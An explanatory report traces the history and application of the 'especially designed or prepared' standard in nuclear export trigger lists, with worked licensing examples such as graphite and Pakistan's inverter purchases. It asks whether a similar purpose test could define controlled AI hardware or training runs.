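# The "especially designed or prepared" standard in nuclear export trigger lists, and whether it could define controlled AI hardware or training runs

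## What is a nuclear trigger list, and where does the phrase "especially designed or prepared" come from?

A nuclear trigger list is a list of materials and equipment that supplier countries will export only if the nuclear material involved comes under international inspection. Exporting a listed item "triggers" the inspection. Two groups of supplier countries, the Zangger Committee and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG), keep such lists. Both lists go back to one sentence in the Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons (NPT), which opened for signature in 1968. That sentence applies the controls to uranium and plutonium, and also to equipment and materials "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) for producing or handling them. The treaty does not define the phrase. Supplier governments have been working out a definition since 1971, more or less item by item, and the result can affect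 whether a company is free to ship a particular pump or valve.

### Nuclear material, safeguards and licences

Fissionable material has atoms that can split and release energy, slowly in a reactor or all at once in a bomb. Mined uranium is useless for a bomb because only about 0.7 percent of it is uranium-235, the variety that readily keeps a chain reaction going, and almost all the rest is uranium-238. Enrichment means raising the share of uranium-235, to a few percent for most power reactors and to around 90 percent for a typical weapon. The standard machine for this is the gas centrifuge, which spins uranium gas at high speed in a tube called a rotor so that the slightly heavier molecules containing uranium-238 collect near the wall.

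Plutonium offers a second route to a bomb. It forms inside a reactor when uranium-238 absorbs neutrons, and it stays mixed with the used fuel until a plant dissolves the fuel and separates the plutonium chemically, which is called reprocessing. Enrichment and reprocessing both have civilian uses. Nuclear trade controls exist because a plant bought to make reactor fuel can also make material for the core of a weapon.

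Governments mostly rely on two tools. One is safeguards, the accounting and inspection system of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). A state reports what nuclear material it holds and where, and inspectors check the reports against the material itself. These checks are meant to detect the diversion of material to weapons, but inspectors have no power to prevent it. The other tool is export licensing. A company that wants to ship a controlled item must apply to its own government for a licence, because no international body issues them.

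### The bargain in Article III.2

The NPT defines nuclear-weapon states as those that exploded a nuclear device before 1967. Under the treaty, non-nuclear-weapon states promise never to acquire nuclear weapons and, in Article III.1, accept safeguards on all their peaceful nuclear activities. Article III.2 restricts what every party may supply to non-nuclear-weapon states for peaceful purposes. It covers nuclear material, as well as equipment and materials "especially designed or prepared for the processing, use or production of special fissionable material". Parties promise not to supply either unless the nuclear material "shall be subject to the safeguards required by this Article".

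Under the clause, a supplier may sell a reactor or even an enrichment plant, as long as inspectors can check the uranium or plutonium passing through it.

Inspectors track the nuclear material, and the equipment matters only because of what it will process or produce. In *The Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty*, the diplomat Mohamed Shaker (1980) gives the example of a country outside the treaty that has plenty of its own uranium but has to import the equipment for its reactors and reprocessing plants. No nuclear material crosses a border, so a rule covering only material would not apply to the sale. Because the rule also covers equipment, the plutonium that comes out of those plants falls under safeguards.

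A rule about equipment still needs a limit, because a nuclear plant also contains ordinary pipes, cranes and light bulbs. Shaker thought it unnecessary to follow the use of everything a supplier might furnish. He read "especially designed" as limiting words that should confine control to items such as ceramic barriers for gaseous diffusion plants (an older enrichment method that forces uranium gas through a porous wall), and heavy water and nuclear-grade graphite, which slow down neutrons in certain reactors. Shaker was an early and sympathetic reader of the phrase, but his examples depend on more than design. The barrier is a manufactured part with one obvious job, while heavy water and graphite are substances with uses outside the nuclear industry, and it is purity that makes graphite fit for a reactor.

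The export condition adds little for importers inside the treaty, because they have already accepted safeguards on everything. It matters most for sales to countries outside the treaty, which in the 1970s included India, Israel, Pakistan, South Africa, Argentina and Brazil. But as Shaker explains, the safeguards on these sales covered only the transferred goods and the material they produced. A country could keep an inspected foreign reactor on one site and build uninspected facilities on another.

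The duty falls on the seller, and sellers did not always comply. Shaker records that the United States kept supplying nuclear material without IAEA safeguards to Euratom (European Atomic Energy Community) members that had not yet joined the treaty. In March 1972 American officials admitted that this violated Article III.2, but they decided not to comply immediately, reasoning that the Europeans were negotiating a safeguards agreement in good faith.

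### Who wrote the words

The phrase originated with the United States, as far as the negotiating record shows. The best evidence is a formerly secret official history, the U.S. Department of State's *The U.S. Arms Control and Disarmament Agency During the Johnson Administration* (2018). The agency drafted most American positions, and Robert Lambert's chapter on the treaty quotes successive versions of the safeguards article as American officials tried them out on allies and the Soviet Union.

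The American draft treaty of 1965 had a safeguards article that American officials thought was too weak. Early in 1966 Senator John Pastore proposed that countries transfer nuclear material and equipment only under international safeguards, and the American delegation in Geneva received instructions to seek something similar. Italy objected that this would discriminate against countries without nuclear weapons. Britain rejected a Canadian compromise that would have required it to open all its peaceful nuclear activities to inspectors, and the Americans shelved the text.

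In late January 1967 they tried again with a draft that went to Canada, Britain and the Euratom countries. It forbade the supply of "specialized equipment or non-nuclear material" for processing, using or producing fissionable material unless "such material and equipment" came under safeguards. Read literally, this wording would have put the equipment itself under inspection.

West Germany was already uneasy about the treaty, partly because it feared that inspectors from Eastern Europe would use their visits for industrial espionage. William Foster, the agency's director, went to Bonn in March to ease its concerns. The German disarmament commissioner suggested confining safeguards to the flow of fissionable material, and Foster agreed that they should apply only to such material. On March 31 the Americans gave six allied governments a rewritten article. It replaced "specialized equipment"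 with equipment or material "especially designed or prepared" for the job, and it applied safeguards only to the special fissionable material.

The German complaint probably accounts for the second of those changes. The first is harder to explain, and Lambert prints the new wording without comment. Whether or not anyone intended it, the new wording changes the meaning. "Specialized" describes an item as it is, so an engineer could in principle judge it by inspection, whereas "designed or prepared" refers to what somebody did to the item and for what purpose. "Prepared" also seems to cover an item that a manufacturer adapted from something else.

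The Soviet Union adopted the American wording almost intact. On August 24, 1967, the two powers put identical draft treaties before the disarmament conference in Geneva, with Article III left blank because they could not agree on safeguards. Days later, American negotiators still complained that the Soviet version of the article lacked precise language on exports. On September 1, the Soviet ambassador, Alexei Roshchin, offered a compromise whose second paragraph has the same substance and nearly the same wording as today's Article III.2. The next part of Lambert's history, also from the U.S. Department of State (2018), includes Washington's first assessment that the Soviet draft "accepted the substance of our export provision".

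Two governments asked for definitions in 1967, but of terms other than "especially designed or prepared". In April, at a meeting of the NATO allies, Belgium suggested attaching a glossary of agreed definitions, with "nuclear weapons" as the example. The Belgian representative came closer to asking about the phrase in September, after seeing the Soviet compromise, by saying that Article III should have agreed interpretations as the first two articles did. Switzerland had no seat at the Geneva conference and sent its views in writing. It wanted more precise definitions of terms in Articles I and II, which contain the basic promises about weapons, and it proposed compulsory arbitration for disputes over what the treaty meant. The American and Soviet chairmen circulated the Swiss paper and, according to the U.S. Department of State, made no formal reply.

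The chairmen had some reason to leave the wording general. Talks over Article III had nearly caused the treaty to fail several times, and in September American and Soviet negotiators agreed that the treaty could only set general principles for inspection procedures, with the exact terms of safeguards to be negotiated later with the IAEA. The equipment phrase was also left general, but the treaty did not say who would define it.

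Switzerland returned to the point when it ratified the treaty in March 1977. It attached a declaration, printed in the United Nations' *Treaty on the Non-Proliferation of Nuclear Weapons* (1977), that it would accept only those definitions of the Article III.2 equipment phrase "which it has expressly approved". The declaration also stated Switzerland's understanding that the treaty's controls would not put Swiss industry at a disadvantage against foreign competitors. The two statements are connected because a definition of EDP equipment is also a list of products that a country's manufacturers can no longer sell freely.

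### Fifteen suppliers in Vienna

The suppliers had drawn up a first definition among themselves by the time of the Swiss declaration. Between 1971 and 1974, 15 states that had joined the treaty or expected to join it met informally in Vienna, according to a working paper by the Zangger Committee (2026) for that year's treaty review conference. The group was named after its chair, Claude Zangger, a Swiss professor. It set out to agree on what counted as EDP equipment and material, and on conditions for exporting it "on a basis of fair commercial competition".

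That last phrase explains much of why the meetings happened. Suppose two countries both make a component for reprocessing plants. One reads Article III.2 broadly and requires a buyer outside the treaty to accept safeguards first. The other reads it narrowly and ships the component without requiring safeguards. The first country loses the order, the buyer still gets the component, and no inspector sees the plutonium. Each supplier therefore had a motive to read Article III.2 as narrowly as its most relaxed competitor did, and only a reading that all of them would apply could remove that motive. Canada had raised a related worry in 1967, that it would be at a commercial disadvantage if it had to accept safeguards at home and its competitors did not.

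In 1972 the committee reached consensus on a set of "understandings", recorded in two memoranda. Memorandum A deals with nuclear material. It separates source material (natural uranium, depleted uranium and thorium) from special fissionable material (plutonium-239, uranium-233, and uranium enriched in the isotopes 235 or 233). This part was easy because a chemist can establish what a substance is. Memorandum B deals with the EDP half of Article III.2. It now covers reactors and the non-nuclear materials used in them, along with plants and equipment for reprocessing, making fuel, enriching uranium, producing heavy water and converting uranium from one chemical form to another. An annex describes the items in more detail. Members have lengthened it many times through amendments they call "clarifications", most recently in November 2025.

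Three conditions of supply apply when the buyer is a non-nuclear-weapon state outside the treaty. The nuclear material that the buyer receives, or that it processes or produces in the facility concerned, must not go into nuclear explosives. The buyer must have an agreement with the IAEA that puts the supply under safeguards. It also may not re-export the goods to another such state unless that state accepts safeguards too.

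None of this is binding in international law, because the rules are formally a set of separate national promises rather than a signed agreement. Each member sent the others a diplomatic note declaring that it would carry out the understandings through its own export legislation. Most members also wrote identical letters to the head of the IAEA, who published them in September 1974. The committee's own history of its first two decades, reprinted in the *NPT Briefing Book 2026* (2026), dates the final memoranda to August 14, 1974 and states that the understandings "have no status in international law". It also describes the members' one early means of checking on each other, a confidential return every April listing exports, or licences for exports, to non-nuclear-weapon states outside the treaty.

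Article III.2 binds every party to the treaty, although the committee's interpretation of it is optional. If a party sold enrichment equipment to a country outside the treaty without safeguards, other governments could accuse it of breaking the treaty and cite the trigger list as evidence of what suppliers now understand "especially designed or prepared" to mean. The seller could answer that it never agreed to that definition, which is more or less the position Switzerland reserved in 1977. In member countries, the list normally operates through domestic law, and an exporter who ignores it can face prosecution.

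The committee now has 39 members, including China, Russia and the United States. It decides by consensus, according to the Zangger Committee's *History*, so the list contains only entries that no member blocked.

### The 1974 test and the Nuclear Suppliers Group

In May 1974, while the Vienna group was finishing its memoranda, India exploded a nuclear device and described it as peaceful. The plutonium came from a research reactor that Canada had supplied. According to the U.S. Department of State history, American officials were discussing reports of Indian interest in a "peaceful" explosion as early as 1966, and whether Canada could help prevent it.

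Seven governments began meeting in London the following year: Canada, France, Japan, the Soviet Union, the United Kingdom, the United States and West Germany. The group was first called the London Club and later became the NSG. Its own account, circulated through the IAEA as *Communication Received from the Permanent Mission of the Argentine Republic* (2026), says that the explosion (it does not name India) showed members that technology sold for peaceful purposes could be misused and that the conditions of sale might have to change. The Zangger Committee interprets a clause of the treaty and admits only parties to it. France, a major supplier, had refused to sign, and a rule that French companies could ignore was of little use. The London meetings could include suppliers outside the treaty.

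The NSG borrowed from the committee's trigger list and published its guidelines in 1978. The two lists remain very close, and members now coordinate changes to them. The larger differences are in the conditions a buyer must accept. Under the NSG guidelines, the importing government gives formal assurances, physically protects the goods against theft, and promises not to pass on the most sensitive items without the supplier's consent. Suppliers should be particularly careful with enrichment and reprocessing. The guidelines also cover technology, including software, and apply to sales between members as well as to outsiders.

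The biggest difference came in 1992, when NSG members agreed that a non-nuclear-weapon state must accept safeguards on all its current and future nuclear activities before it can buy trigger-list items. Under the Zangger Committee's conditions, the country with one inspected foreign reactor and one uninspected home-built plant can still buy parts for the reactor, because the committee requires safeguards only on what the sale involves. Under the NSG's conditions, it must first accept safeguards on the plant as well. Since 1994, NSG governments have also had to refuse a sale unless they are satisfied that it would not contribute to the spread of nuclear weapons, even if the buyer belongs to the treaty and has the required paperwork.

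The NSG has the same legal status as the committee. Its guidelines are not binding in themselves. Members apply them through national law, and the group does not decide collectively on licence applications. Outright refusals seem to be uncommon. According to the NSG, few parties to the treaty have ever been denied a listed item, and almost all refusals have concerned countries with nuclear programmes outside safeguards.

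### Equipment with one purpose and equipment with several

Some of the goods that a weapons programme needs are dual-use items, which have both nuclear and ordinary industrial or military uses. A precision lathe, for example, can cut parts for centrifuges or cars. The suppliers' position is that dual-use items fall outside the treaty phrase. According to the IAEA circular, a dual-use item "cannot be defined as EDP equipment", so the Zangger Committee has no mandate to list such items. The NSG does list them, in a second set of guidelines dating from 1992, with lighter conditions so that a factory with no nuclear business can still buy a lathe.

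The NSG describes its trigger list as illustrative. The entries are examples, and the underlying test is whether an item meets the EDP standard, so an item could meet the standard without being named. The dual-use list is definitive. Its entries are narrow and technical, and it excludes any item that doesn't fit a description. In 2004 the NSG decided that members should also have legal power to control nuclear-related items on neither list if those items are, or may be, intended for a nuclear weapons programme.

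These rules apply three kinds of test, and the same metal tube can pass one and fail another. EDP is a purpose test, which depends on what somebody designed or adapted an item to do. A dual-use entry is usually a parameter test, which depends on whether a measurable property, such as strength or purity, passes a stated value. The 2004 power is a use condition, which depends on what a particular buyer means to do with a particular shipment, whatever the item was made for.

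A similar choice arises for anyone who wants to regulate the making of powerful AI systems. The relevant hardware is the AI accelerator, a chip that quickly performs the arithmetic used to train and run AI models, and that can also do other work. A training run is the computation that produces or changes a model by using data to adjust its internal numbers, and training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations (FLOP) in the run. A law or treaty has to define which chips and runs it restricts. It could define them by a number, as a parameter test does, or, like the trigger lists, by what a chip was designed for or what a training run was meant to produce. Whether a purpose test could work for a chip that also runs finished models, or for a computation whose result may have thousands of uses, depends a good deal on how well it has worked for centrifuges and reactors.

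## How does a government decide whether an item meets the test?

A licensing officer cannot decide whether a pump proposed for export meets the "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) standard just by searching the trigger list for pumps, because the entries are only examples of what meets it. The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) has not written a checklist for the standard, although it refers to "the EDP criteria" in a description of itself that the IAEA circulated in May 2026. The NSG's *Guidelines for Nuclear Transfers* (2023) defines terms as ordinary as "use", "production" and "program", but not "especially designed or prepared".

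An officer therefore has to work out the criteria from the entries and their notes, which is harder than applying the dual-use list's narrow technical descriptions.

### How the entries work

The trigger list's categories are mostly reactors and other complete plants, which hardly need a purpose test. For example, the entry for complete reactors covers any reactor that can sustain a controlled fission chain reaction, whatever its builder intended.

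The phrase "especially designed or prepared" links a piece of equipment to one of these plants, which makes the treaty's test easier to apply. An officer looking at a steel tank only has to ask whether it was made for a reprocessing plant, rather than the more abstract question of whether it was made for "the processing, use or production of special fissionable material".

An annex then lists the equipment item by item. A typical entry has a sentence setting its scope and a note describing what such equipment usually looks like. Most of the scope sentences repeat the treaty phrase rather than define it, but they narrow the function that the officer has to look for, such as holding a reactor core or dissolving used fuel. The notes give the officer clues for identifying the equipment, usually qualified by "normally" or "typically", so an item that lacks the usual feature may still fall within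 the entry.

### Five entries and the tests inside them

The entry for reactor vessels relies on purpose alone. It covers metal vessels, and major factory-made parts of them, "especially designed or prepared to contain the core of a nuclear reactor". It sets no minimum size or strength, and under a note, it applies regardless of pressure rating. The test works here because it is hard to think of another reason to build such a vessel, and the drawings would normally show where the core goes.

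Primary coolant pumps, which circulate the fluid that carries heat out of the core, are harder to recognise because refineries and chemical works also use large pumps for hot fluid under pressure. The scope sentence again depends only on purpose, but the note lists some features the officer can look for. These include elaborate seals against leaks, a motor enclosed in the same sealed can as the pump, and a heavy rotating mass that keeps the coolant moving for a while if the power fails.

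The note also covers any pump certified to the Class 1 rules in the nuclear section of the American Society of Mechanical Engineers' code, or to an equivalent standard. A manufacturer would have little reason to pay for that certificate unless it hoped to sell to a reactor builder, so the certificate is written evidence of purpose that an officer can check without taking the pump apart. A pump without one could still be EDP, but the officer would have to rely on other evidence.

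Fuel cladding is the metal tubing that holds a reactor's fuel. The entry covers zirconium tubes especially designed or prepared for this use, in quantities above 10 kilograms. Suppliers treat smaller amounts as too small to matter, whatever their purpose. As a clue to purpose, the note adds that the metal typically contains less than one part of hafnium to 500 parts of zirconium by weight. Hafnium occurs naturally with zirconium and absorbs neutrons, so a fuel maker wants it removed, but most other buyers have no reason to care.

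Elsewhere in the list, quantity does serve as evidence of purpose. Some stationary parts of a gas centrifuge are easy to make from ordinary materials, so a single part proves little. But an enrichment plant needs a great many of them, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group notes that quantities "can provide an important indication of end use".

The other two entries, for heavy water and graphite, cover substances. Substances are not designed the way equipment is, so these entries combine a measured property with a quantity and a use condition.

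Heavy water contains deuterium, a heavier form of hydrogen. The entry applies when the material has more than one deuterium atom for every 5,000 hydrogen atoms, a recipient country gets more than 200 kilograms of deuterium in a calendar year (roughly a tonne of pure heavy water), and the material is for use in a nuclear reactor. Ordinary water already has about one deuterium atom per 6,400 hydrogen atoms, so almost any product deliberately enriched in deuterium will meet the first condition. Whether the entry applies therefore depends mostly on the quantity and the intended use.

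For graphite, the values are a purity better than 5 parts per million "boron equivalent" and a density above 1.50 grams per cubic centimetre, in quantities above 1 kilogram, again for use in a reactor. Impurities matter because they absorb neutrons, and boron does so strongly. The measure converts every other impurity into the amount of boron that would absorb as many neutrons:

boron equivalent of impurity Z = concentration of Z × (σ_Z × A_B) / (σ_B × A_Z)

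Here σ is the element's tendency to capture slow neutrons, A is its atomic mass, and B stands for boron. The laboratory adds up the results for all the impurities, including any boron. With standard nuclear data, one part per million of gadolinium counts as about 4.4 parts per million of boron, while the same amount of iron counts as less than a thousandth of a part per million. A block can contain a fair amount of iron and still be nuclear grade, but two parts per million of gadolinium would disqualify it.

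Any competent laboratory will get the same answer from the calculation, but the use condition depends on the customer. Under a note to both entries, the exporting government determines whether a shipment is for reactor use. The entries don't cover shipments for any other use.

### What "prepared" adds to "designed"

The scope sentences nearly always pair "designed" with "prepared", and the suppliers have not explained how the two differ. The natural reading is that "designed" refers to what an engineer intended when drawing up the item, while "prepared" refers to what someone did to an item whose basic design may be ordinary. The heavy-water entries support this reading, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group's *Explanation and Comparison Table of Changes* (2023) gives the reasoning behind the newest of them.

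In 2023 the NSG added an entry for steel columns in which deuterium passes between hydrogen gas and water at moderate temperatures and pressures. According to the NSG, the equipment in these processes differs little from what the chemical industry already uses, except for a water-repellent platinum catalyst that is hard to make cheaply on a large scale. The entry covers complete columns packed with that catalyst, so an engineer could turn a fairly standard column into a trigger-list item by packing it.

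Assembling ordinary equipment can also count as preparation. The Nuclear Suppliers Group accepts that items which individually fail the test "can be assembled into systems which are especially designed or prepared" for producing heavy water. One example is the distillation system that raises heavy water to the concentration a reactor needs. An officer who reviewed each item separately could approve them all without noticing that together they form a system that meets the test.

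The NSG has also used the test to remove an item from the list. An older entry covered infrared analysers able to measure high deuterium concentrations while a plant is running. Unusually for the trigger list, the entry specified only technical performance and did not mention purpose. The NSG deleted it in 2023 because the analysers used in heavy-water plants are not especially designed or prepared for making heavy water. The entry had been on the list for years, so an item can go a long time without being checked against the EDP standard when its entry is easy to apply without it.

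Two instruments that do much the same job can be treated differently because they were designed for different purposes. The list includes neutron measurement systems especially designed or prepared to work with the automatic controls of a reprocessing plant, but it excludes neutron instruments designed for nuclear accounting and safeguards, though both might measure the same plutonium in the same building. An officer would probably have to learn from the specifications whether the maker built an instrument to connect to those controls.

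### Items that no entry names

Because the list is illustrative, governments have allowed themselves to control items it doesn't name. For reactors, the lists draw a "functionally defined boundary" around the items within or attached directly to the reactor vessel, the equipment that controls the power level in the core, and the components that normally contain, touch or control the primary coolant. Exports of the whole set of major items inside this boundary must meet the supply conditions. When items are sold separately, the conditions apply to those the list names, and each government reserves the right to apply them to the others inside the boundary.

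Reactor valves have no entry of their own, but a valve in the primary coolant circuit touches the coolant, so it lies inside the boundary. One government may require a trigger-list licence for it and another may not, without either breaking the rules. A valve on the building's drinking water supply lies outside the boundary. This test depends on where an item sits in the plant, which is easier to establish than someone's intent, at least if the officer has the plant's layout plan.

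Under the Zangger Committee's latest list, published in the IAEA's *Communication dated 13 November 2025 received from the Permanent Mission of Denmark* (2025), each member government also keeps the right to interpret the procedures for itself. It may control relevant items beyond those in the annex too, so the list works as an agreed minimum.

The suppliers openly admit that they have not solved the problem of component parts. If a complete coolant pump needs a licence, a seller could try to ship the casing, motor and seals separately. The first general note to the NSG's list states that transfers of component parts should not defeat the object of the controls. Each government is to take "such actions as it can", and to continue seeking "a workable definition for component parts" that all suppliers could use. The same words appear in the IAEA's *Nuclear Transfers* (1995), which announced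 the principle, and the suppliers were still seeking a definition in the July 2023 text, 28 years later.

It is hard to write a general rule for parts, probably because any such rule would cover too much or too little. A rule covering every part of a listed item would reach bolts and gaskets, while one covering only parts with no other use would let a buyer get most of a machine without a licence and make the rest domestically. Suppliers have instead decided about parts one entry at a time. For example, the lid of a reactor vessel counts as a major part of the vessel, and certain centrifuge parts have their own entries.

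Purpose is the only test for software. The NSG guidelines apply to software "especially designed or prepared" for the development, production or use of any listed item, and governments should scrutinise it as closely as the item itself, as far as their national laws permit. The 1995 guidelines controlled technology, meaning the specific information needed to develop, produce or use a listed item, but had no such provision for software.

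A program written to run a centrifuge plant would seem to meet the test clearly. A general engineering package that a centrifuge designer happens to use would seem to fall outside it, because nobody wrote it for centrifuges, even if it helps the designer more than a specialised program would. If somebody has adapted a general package with centrifuge data and settings, the answer would depend on the meaning of "prepared", because the entry has no threshold that could settle it. There is one large exemption, for software in the public domain, which the guidelines define as software available without restrictions on passing it on. Copyright does not count as such a restriction.

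### Clarifications from 1978 to 2025

The Zangger Committee first clarified its trigger list in December 1978, when it added heavy-water plants and a few items for enriching uranium. Members then added detail one technology at a time, covering centrifuge equipment in 1984, reprocessing in 1985, gaseous diffusion in 1990 and further heavy-water equipment in 1992. In April 1994 they made the largest expansion of the enrichment section up to then, adding detailed equipment lists for several other methods, including lasers. They revised the reactor and fuel sections in 1996 and added uranium conversion plants in 2000.

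Since then the changes have mostly been smaller. A 2008 amendment added valves for centrifuge plants. The committee issued an updated list in June 2014, a year after the NSG finished a three-year review that made 54 amendments to its own two lists. In 2017 the committee clarified the treatment of neutron detectors and heavy water, among other things. The 2020 amendment dealt with graphite and some reprocessing equipment. In November 2025, members adopted the changes the NSG had made to the heavy-water sections in July 2023, including the new columns and the deletion of the infrared analysers.

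The table shows this effect in particular entries by comparing their text in the IAEA's *Communications Received from Members Regarding the Export of Nuclear Material* (1990) with that in the committee's list of November 2025.

| Item | Scope in 1990 | Scope in November 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| Complete reactors | Left out reactors designed to make no more than 100 grams of plutonium a year | No exemption for low output |
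| Reactor vessels | Only vessels able to withstand the coolant's operating pressure | Any pressure rating |
| Primary coolant pumps | Only pumps for liquid metal | Pumps for any primary coolant |
| Zirconium tubes | Over 500 kg in 12 months, with a fixed hafnium limit | Over 10 kg, with low hafnium as a typical sign |
| Heavy water | Over 200 kg of deuterium a year, for reactor use | The same, with a note on who decides the use |
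| Graphite | Over 30 tonnes in 12 months, for any use | Over 1 kg, for reactor use only |

Some of these changes are hard to describe as clarifications. Water cools most of the world's power reactors, but in 1990 the list did not cover the pumps that circulate it. The committee widened the pump entry to include them in 1994. The treaty had not changed, and a pump built for a water-cooled reactor was presumably just as specially designed before the revision as after it. An exporter who correctly read the earlier list as leaving these pumps out would arguably still have been wrong about what the treaty covered.

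The table also shows that measured properties have moved from the scope sentences into the notes. In 1990, the entry excluded zirconium tubes with slightly too much hafnium, even if a manufacturer had made them for a reactor. Now the hafnium content is only evidence. Similarly, the 1990 entry for vessels in which acid dissolves used fuel covered only tanks whose shape prevented an accidental chain reaction. According to the current note, such shapes "are not a necessity", because an operator can get the same protection by keeping the batches small. These changes make an entry harder to design around, but they also require more judgment from the officer.

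The Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) list of July 2023 appears to be the current one. The NSG generally announces changes on its website after each annual plenary and sends a consolidated version of the list to the IAEA every three years. Its latest such announcement is *NSG Part 1 & 2 Control Lists Updated* (2023). The account that the IAEA circulated in May 2026 mentions no list changes at the 2024 and 2025 plenaries, but this is weak evidence by itself because its paragraph on the 2023 plenary also omits the changes made there.

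### Why graphite and heavy water depend on use

In 1990 the graphite entry applied regardless of intended use. Anyone selling more than 30 tonnes of sufficiently pure and dense graphite to one country within a year was selling a trigger-list item, even if the customer only wanted it for industrial furnaces. This made sense as long as graphite of that purity was a special product, because the purity showed that somebody had prepared it for a reactor.

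Manufacturing then improved, and by 2005 most American bulk graphite met the nuclear purity standard, according to *Exports of Nuclear Grade Graphite* (2005), a rule from the Bureau of Industry and Security, which licenses dual-use exports within the US Department of Commerce. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which licenses American nuclear exports, had found that most exports of nuclear-grade graphite were for non-nuclear commercial uses. Purity therefore no longer revealed much about the graphite's intended use. A threshold for AI chips could become similarly uninformative if ordinary chips came to meet it.

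The suppliers could have raised the purity standard, but that would have exempted some graphite that was pure enough for a reactor. They added a use condition instead. The new wording, in the IAEA's *Communications of 30 June 1995 Received from Member States* (1995), limits the entry to graphite "for use in a nuclear reactor" and leaves it to the exporting government to determine the use. The 30-tonne threshold stayed at first. It later fell to 1 kilogram, which without the use condition would have subjected almost every commercial sale of pure graphite to nuclear export conditions.

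The United States took ten years to follow. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission kept licensing all exports of nuclear-grade graphite until July 2005, which was allowed because the lists set only a minimum. It then transferred licensing of graphite for non-nuclear uses to the Commerce Department, mainly to spare exporters the paperwork for most destinations.

The Zangger Committee describes its 2020 amendment as clarifying the "decontrol" of graphite not intended for reactors, and its 2025 amendment as clarifying that heavy water is controlled only for reactor use. Both entries were already limited to material "for use in a nuclear reactor", graphite since 1995 and heavy water since at least 1990. The amendments made explicit that material for any other use is outside the entry, and the 2025 note extended to heavy water the rule that the government determines the use.

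One reason to spell this out may have been that "for use in a nuclear reactor" is ambiguous. It can mean that the material is going to a reactor or that it is suitable for one. On the second reading, reactor-grade heavy water would count even if it were going to a chemistry laboratory.

That reading had become inconvenient because demand for deuterium outside the nuclear industry was growing. Nuclear News' *Export control of deuterium shifts from NRC to Commerce Department* (2021) reports that the Nuclear Regulatory Commission gave up licensing exports of deuterium for non-nuclear use in October 2021, citing deuterium's growing role in industry and research. The NSG added its note on reactor use in July 2023, and the Zangger Committee followed in November 2025. It is unclear from the published explanations whether the American decision prompted the other two.

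### One graphite shipment, two buyers

Suppose an American company has 20 tonnes of graphite blocks with a boron equivalent of 2 parts per million and a density of 1.65 grams per cubic centimetre. A laboratory certificate confirms both figures. The blocks meet the trigger-list values for purity and density, and the quantity is far above the 1-kilogram threshold.

The first order comes from a company building a reactor in a non-nuclear-weapon state that belongs to the Non-Proliferation Treaty. The customer states that the graphite blocks will go into the core. The exporter applies to the Nuclear Regulatory Commission, which has authority over graphite for reactor use. The shipment is a trigger-list export, so the NSG's conditions on safeguards and government assurances apply.

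If the reactor order falls through and a manufacturer of electrodes for steel furnaces offers to buy the same blocks, the graphite is no longer a trigger-list item, and Commerce decides whether it can be exported. Entry 1C298 in the American dual-use list covers graphite with these values that is intended for use other than in a reactor. Under the 2005 rule, the company needs a licence to export it to countries that Commerce controls for nuclear proliferation reasons, but not to most others.

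If the American company made the electrodes itself and exported those, the controls would be lighter still. The Department of Energy's *HRP Training Aid Graphite* puts furnace electrodes in the residual class of goods that have no entry on the dual-use list. Such goods usually need no licence unless the particular buyer, destination or use is a problem. Denser blocks could fall under a missile entry, which covers fine-grained graphite of 1.72 grams per cubic centimetre or more, in large enough pieces, because it is usable for rocket nozzles.

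The exporter makes the first judgment about use, because it has to know which agency to approach, but the government makes the final one. Neither suppliers' group has specified in its graphite entry what evidence the government needs. An officer would presumably start with the purchase order and the customer's statement of use, then check whether the customer really makes electrodes and whether 20 tonnes is a plausible amount for its business. The shape of the goods can also help, since blocks with channels drilled for fuel would be hard to explain as electrode stock. Plain blocks, however, could be meant for a reactor or for electrodes.

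The electrode maker could also be lying, or could later resell the blocks to a secret reactor project. If the officer has intelligence suggesting this, the government can determine that the shipment is for reactor use despite the use stated on the order form, and the trigger-list conditions apply again. A second supplier government that receives the same order but lacks the intelligence might reasonably treat it as ordinary industrial trade. The NSG guidelines encourage suppliers to consult each other on sensitive cases, but the buyer may still get its graphite from the second country.

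## Why did supplier states disagree about what the phrase covered?

In the real disputes over "especially designed or prepared" (EDP) goods, governments often disagreed even after sharing their intelligence, unlike in the graphite example, where the second supplier sells because it knows less than the first. The trigger list usually had no entry that plainly fitted the goods. One government would conclude that the goods were therefore not controlled, while another would argue that the treaty's standard still covered them. Some company generally had an order at stake.

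The best-documented arguments over what the phrase covered concern Pakistan, which stayed outside the Non-Proliferation Treaty and in the late 1970s was buying equipment in Europe for a centrifuge plant. A Chinese sale to the same programme raised the question again in the mid-1990s. Iraq's purchases in the 1980s included items that no reasonable reading of the phrase could have covered, and the Nuclear Suppliers Group (NSG) responded with its dual-use list.

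### British inverters

A frequency inverter is an industrial power unit that controls the speed of electric motors. In 1976 the British government learned that Pakistan wanted to buy some from Emerson Industrial Controls in Swindon, the British arm of the American company Emerson Electric. The stated user was an ordnance factory in Rawalpindi. Officials had reason to suspect that the inverters were for a centrifuge plant, but they found no power in British law to stop the export, so they did nothing.

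Early in 1978 Pakistan asked Emerson for more inverters, to a slightly different specification, and technical experts in London became more inclined to think they were for centrifuges. On March 28 the British embassy in Washington asked the State Department, in a short paper, whether the United States regarded inverters as covered by the NSG trigger list and, if so, what powers it had to stop their export.

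Locke (1978), the American official who took the paper, recorded his answers the same day in *UK Inquiry on Exports of Inverters to Pakistan*. He wrote that inverters might fall within "the spirit if not the letter" of the list if the British were right about the end use. He thought any American powers would be in the Commerce Department's regulations, which he did not know well. He also told the British that Washington had no information that Pakistan was working on centrifuges.

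Locke's condition is odd for a purpose test because it made the answer depend on where the inverters were going. Destination and design can coincide if the maker adapts its product to the customer's needs, but sending a standard inverter to a centrifuge plant does not change its design.

It is hard to tell whether Emerson's product was standard. British Foreign Office files cover the affair in some detail, and an online archive published summaries of them in 2023, titled by page and file number. *Page 130 from FCO 372113* (2023) describes a press report that the way the specifications were written suggested a nuclear application. But according to *Pages 125-129 from FCO 372113* (2023), the patented features of the design were not specific to centrifuges, and other manufacturers could have made something similar. So the inverters were probably not "especially designed" for centrifuges, but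 they might have been "especially prepared" if Emerson had changed a general-purpose product to suit a centrifuge plant.

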